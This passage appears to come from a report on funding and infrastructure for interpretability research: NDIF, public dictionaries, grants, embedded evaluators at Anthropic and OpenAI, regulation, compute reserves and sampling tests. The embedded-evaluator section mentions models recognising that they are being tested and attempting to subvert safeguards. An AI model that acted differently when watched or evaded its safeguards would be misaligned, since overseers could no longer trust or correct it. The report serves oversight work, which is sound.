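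Commercial chatbots also serve many people from shared hardware, but they return only outputs, as NDIF's *The Fabric* points out. An interpretability service has to let users change activations in the middle of a computation without affecting each other's results. *NNsight and NDIF* describes how to do this by turning each experiment into a graph. The researcher writes code for PyTorch, a standard software package for neural networks, and a library called NNsight records the operations instead of running them. Links in the graph read values from the model or write values back to it. In one example, the researcher sets three neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 10, which makes it write "lie" instead of "truth".

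NNsight sends the graph to the server, which carries out the operations between the model's own steps and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. The graph's links can't form a loop, so a researcher can't use an activation from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run. The parameters don't change, so the next user gets an unaltered model. Garçon, which Anthropic built for its own staff, let researchers run any code on a remote model. Sharing one copy of the model was therefore unsafe, and each user needed a separate one.

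Sharing saves time only for larger models. On a group's own cluster, loading time grew nearly in proportion to model size. NDIF's users skipped that step, but sending an experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay. Patching was faster through NDIF for models with 3 billion parameters or more, and slower for smaller ones.

NDIF's grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) is worth $9 million, according to *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* from NCSA, the Illinois supercomputing centre that houses the hardware. HigherGov's copy of the award record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, shows $6.2 million committed by August 2025. The grant runs until April 2028, so the rest may still follow.

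The money also pays for software and a national training programme, and the hardware is modest. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one server with eight H200 GPUs, which have about 1.1 TB of memory in total, and six servers with four older A40s each. Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 GB at two bytes per parameter, so the H200 server can't hold it and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 at the same time. NDIF marks both models as "warm" and two smaller Llama models as "hot", which presumably means that users have to wait for the larger models to load. If so, the service is least convenient for the models that universities have the most trouble hosting themselves.

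This is enough hardware for patching and probes, but not for much dictionary training. The eight H200s would need about four weeks to train SAEs on every layer of the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, and nobody else could use them during that time. NDIF provides the compute for each experiment on an open model, but someone else has to provide the one-time compute for training dictionaries.

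Researchers can use NDIF for free if they have an affiliation or a collaborator in the United States. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* counts more than 100 universities and laboratories, and the project credits NDIF and NNsight with over 110 published papers. But anyone can run NNsight on their own machines, so the paper count doesn't show how many needed NDIF's shared hardware.

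A better test would be whether researchers now study larger models. The NDIF team surveyed 184 interpretability papers in 2024 and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which random guessing scores 25%. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since NDIF's service opened.

NDIF has no access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Its designers say companies could run the same software on their own models without releasing the weights. A company that did so would still have to limit what users could save, because a large enough set of activations could help a rival train a copy. Such limits are practical because the server can calculate the result of a patch and send back only a single number.

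### Who pays for a free dictionary

Neuronpedia hosts dictionaries much as NDIF hosts models. Companies and researchers contribute SAEs and transcoders they have trained, and the site stores the texts that activate each latent most strongly, along with a machine-written label. Visitors can use a web browser to search the labels, test latents on their own text, steer some of the models and build attribution graphs. They don't have to run millions of tokens through an SAE themselves to find out what its latents respond to, but someone still has to train the SAE.

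Economists would call a released dictionary a public good, because one team's use leaves no less for others and its owner can't easily keep anyone from using it. Markets tend to undersupply public goods. At $2 per A100-hour, a collection the size of Gemma Scope costs about $360,000 in compute. Suppose a hundred teams would each get $10,000 worth of use from it. The collection would be worth $1 million in total, but a team that paid for it alone would lose $350,000. Thirty-six teams could split the bill and break even, but each would do better to wait for others to pay and then download the result.

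Google and Alibaba paid for dictionaries for their own open models and released them for free. They presumably get some of the value back when outsiders study those models at no charge, and a good collection helps with reputation and hiring. This explains why the free dictionaries cluster around a few companies' open models. The supply is fragile because a company can stop whenever its strategy changes, and users have no contract to enforce. A public funder could fill some gaps by paying for dictionaries for open models whose developers supply none. For a closed model, the money would achieve little unless the developer also let outsiders run experiments.

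### Grants and public computers

The UK government's AI Security Institute launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, with OpenAI among the contributors, and the institute had announced its first 60 grants. Grants range from about £50,000 to £1 million, and projects can also apply for cloud computing. The largest grants could buy more than 600,000 A100-hours, over three times what was used for Gemma Scope. However, much of the money will go to salaries, and interpretability is only one of the subjects the fund supports.

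In early 2025, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences put $10 million into 27 AI safety projects and arranged computing for them through the non-profit Center for AI Safety. The funding averages about $370,000 per project, which would roughly cover the compute for one Gemma Scope and leave nothing for wages. Grants of this size suit probes, patching and work with existing dictionaries.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supplies computing instead of money. It opened as a pilot in January 2024, with Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among its partners. GovCIO's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub* reports that the pilot had supported more than 500 research projects and 5,000 students. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but according to GovExec (2026) it is becoming a permanent part of the NSF's infrastructure. In September the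 NSF announced a centre to coordinate the organisations that lend computers, run the national portal and train users.

NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids for the centre a year before the programme reached this point. NAIRR serves every field of science that uses AI, so interpretability groups compete with many others for time on it. It helps interpretability most clearly, though indirectly, through NDIF, which uses NAIRR resources, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

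California's version, CalCompute, is further behind. The state's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, created a consortium to design a public computing cluster and submit a report by 1 January 2027. The work depends on a separate budget decision, so the law does not guarantee researchers any GPU-hours.

The number of projects is evidence that these programmes reach people, but not that they keep any particular method in use. A group might have studied the same question on a smaller model without help. Funders could find out cheaply whether awards make a difference by asking applicants which model and which checks they would use with and without one, then comparing papers by successful applicants with papers by those who narrowly missed out.

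### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly pursue their own goals, gives three reasons why this is too late in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do damage inside the company long before the public gets it. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo proposes that evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Of the three problems, white-box methods have the best record on test recognition, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour appeared only after Anthropic's researchers altered its activations.

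Anthropic was the first to try such an arrangement. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive employee-like access by 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information and decides what falls into them.

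The first results came in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR was able to list what was missing, so readers know roughly how much they have to take on trust.

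Similar redactions in an interpretability report would be more damaging. A circuit is convincing when someone else can repeat the intervention and get the same result, and a reader without the weights can't repeat it even if the report is complete. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that reproducing a test may require a model's weights.

OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards.

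OpenAI will give Apollo training checkpoints and the tools and compute it needs to run its own tests. This is unusual because OpenAI will cover the marginal cost of experiments on a frontier model as well as permitting them. It is unclear whether Apollo will use that compute to examine activations.

Goodfire, the fourth assessor, has the only plainly white-box task. Its interpretability researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the extra help but thinks it looks a lot like contract work, because the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That seems right. Goodfire has said it will publish some findings, but outsiders can't count on them to show whether a model is safe, because the work has a different purpose.

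The other assessors have less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee outside an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

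A harder objection is that outside evaluators may not be independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR has disclosed that it shares a building with some AI company staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would have to step aside.

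Money is probably the lesser problem for METR, which announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, nearly eight times NDIF's whole award. Goodfire is a company looking for customers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined, which counts in its favour, but a firm that hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to soften its criticism of that developer's models.

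Fixed-term government funding would help with both kinds of dependence, particularly if a public body chose the evaluators and companies could not dismiss them. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

Companies also have reason to worry about the security of their weights. In two security incidents at METR this year, attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator who works on the developer's premises and equipment doesn't need a copy of the weights. Embedding therefore addresses most of this concern, but it makes the evaluator rely on the company for every tool and GPU-hour. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve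 little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if nobody acts on what they find.

### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to give evaluation teams enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. They must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment or they search for evaluators and find none.

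Under the code, developers give some independent evaluators free access to a released model's most capable version, its version with the fewest safeguards, and its written reasoning, but the code doesn't list access to activations. A developer can meet its commitments with benchmarks and adversarial testing, so the code might lead to funding for a white-box evaluation but doesn't require one.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 under SB 315, which became law in July 2026. The law does not appear to require white-box methods, and an auditor who only had to check whether a company followed its own safety plan could rely mostly on documents and interviews.

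Other proposals could change this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, suggests federal legislation with five elements, including testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. He writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies have also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Neither this pledge nor any of the laws described here requires white-box analysis.

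A law requiring a particular method would be a mistake. If a legislature had required SAEs in 2024, developers would have had to keep paying for them after Google DeepMind's researchers had turned to other methods. A safer rule would entitle evaluators to run experiments on weights and activations, with a stated amount of compute, and let them choose the method, so that the choice would depend less on what the developer is willing to pay for.

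### Reserving compute inside a company

A developer could set aside a fixed share of training compute for analysis every time it trains a model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 1% of training compute is 6.3 × 10²² FLOPs, or about 175,000 A100-hours, which is nearly as much as Gemma Scope used. SAEs on every layer would use about an eighth of that, leaving plenty for labels, exact tests and repeats with new random seeds. Because the reserve would grow with training compute, it would not shrink in relative terms the way OpenAI's 20% pledge did.

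A worse problem with the pledge was that nobody outside the company could check it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a reporting system meant mainly to slow AI development, but its records would also show whether a company had kept a promise about safety research. The company would log every job with its GPU-hours and details such as the owner, the code and the data. AI classifiers and human reviewers would separate capabilities work from everything else. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

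Dean and Larsen also want each report to describe about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. This is a decent defence against large-scale relabelling. If 10% of the compute reported as outside capabilities research is mislabelled, the chance that all 30 projects are genuine is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance rises to 55%, so a careful company could probably hide a small amount in any one report. Hiding it over a year of reports would be harder, provided that auditors could recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

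The proposal is not precise enough for a safety reserve. In Larsen and Dean's blog example, research with no real effect on capabilities takes 4% of a company's compute before any reallocation and 11% afterwards. They think additional auditing measures could limit errors to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than the entire 4%. An audit with that margin of error could confirm a big cut in capabilities research without confirming that interpretability got its share. Larsen and Dean say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

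Their definition of capabilities work could even hurt interpretability because, like Westover and Sheffield's, it includes safety work that also helps capabilities. Goodfire's debugging of OpenAI's training runs would probably count as capabilities work. Under the 15% cap they discuss, such work would have to compete with training for a small allowance, whereas research with no practical use to the developer would be exempt. A separate budget line for analysis of the company's own models would avoid this, but it would also give companies a reason to call ordinary debugging "interpretability".

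A reserve that covers safety research in general leaves the choice of method to the company's managers. Anthropic's 6% figure, for example, has no breakdown by method. Supporting costly methods in particular would require a reserve for them, or a rule that every important finding from a cheap method must get some exact checking.

### Paying for exact tests on a sample

Under any of these arrangements, funders could pay for methods that don't work. A funder who had given every university its own SAEs in 2024 would have spent the money on a poor tool for building classifiers before the comparisons with linear probes came out. Funders can reduce this risk by paying for a test of the method first and expanding support only if it passes.

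Attribution patching would be a good method to test first, because researchers rely on it for large models and its errors vary widely from task to task. To find out how often it overlooks important neurons in Llama 3.1 70B, a funder could pay to patch every neuron at every position of a 50-token prompt. Each prompt would take about 115 million runs and 2,200 A100-hours, or $4,400 at $2 per hour, so 400 prompts would cost about $1.8 million.

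A sample is enough to estimate the error rate. On each prompt, the researchers choose 5,000 neuron-position pairs at random, patch only those, and compare the true effects with the estimated ones. The 400 prompts need 2 million runs, which take about 39 A100-hours and cost less than $80. Short jobs leave much of a chip's capacity unused, but even at a tenth of the assumed speed, the bill would be under $800.

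If one combination in 10,000 has a large effect, the sample will contain about 200 of them. If attribution patching ranks 40 of those 200 too low for anyone to notice, its miss rate is about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 26%. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater because the method tends to make the same errors on prompts from the same task. The funder should therefore require many different tasks, with a few prompts from each.

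The neurons must be chosen at random, because checking only those with the largest estimates would never reveal an important neuron that the estimates missed. Random sampling becomes inefficient when important neurons are very rare. If only one neuron in a million were important, the researchers would need 200 million runs to find 200 of them. The compute would cost about $8,000, which most grants could still cover.

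Labour would cost more than compute in either case. A month of an engineer's time at $100 an hour is about $16,000, so the original test would need a grant of less than $20,000. The team could also run the patches through NDIF, which hosts this model, and spend the whole grant on people. The retraining check that Chen and colleagues skipped for their 7-billion-parameter model is in the same range, at roughly $2,000 of compute.

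A sample gives only an error rate. An auditor can't use it to identify which neurons attribution patching missed on some other prompt, and the rate may not carry over to the next model. But a funder could repeat the test for each major open model at little expense and publish the results, so that everyone who used attribution patching would know how far to trust it. Repeating the test on a closed frontier model would require the developer's permission. Under the terms that METR and Apollo have accepted, the developer would also have some control over how much of the evidence became public.
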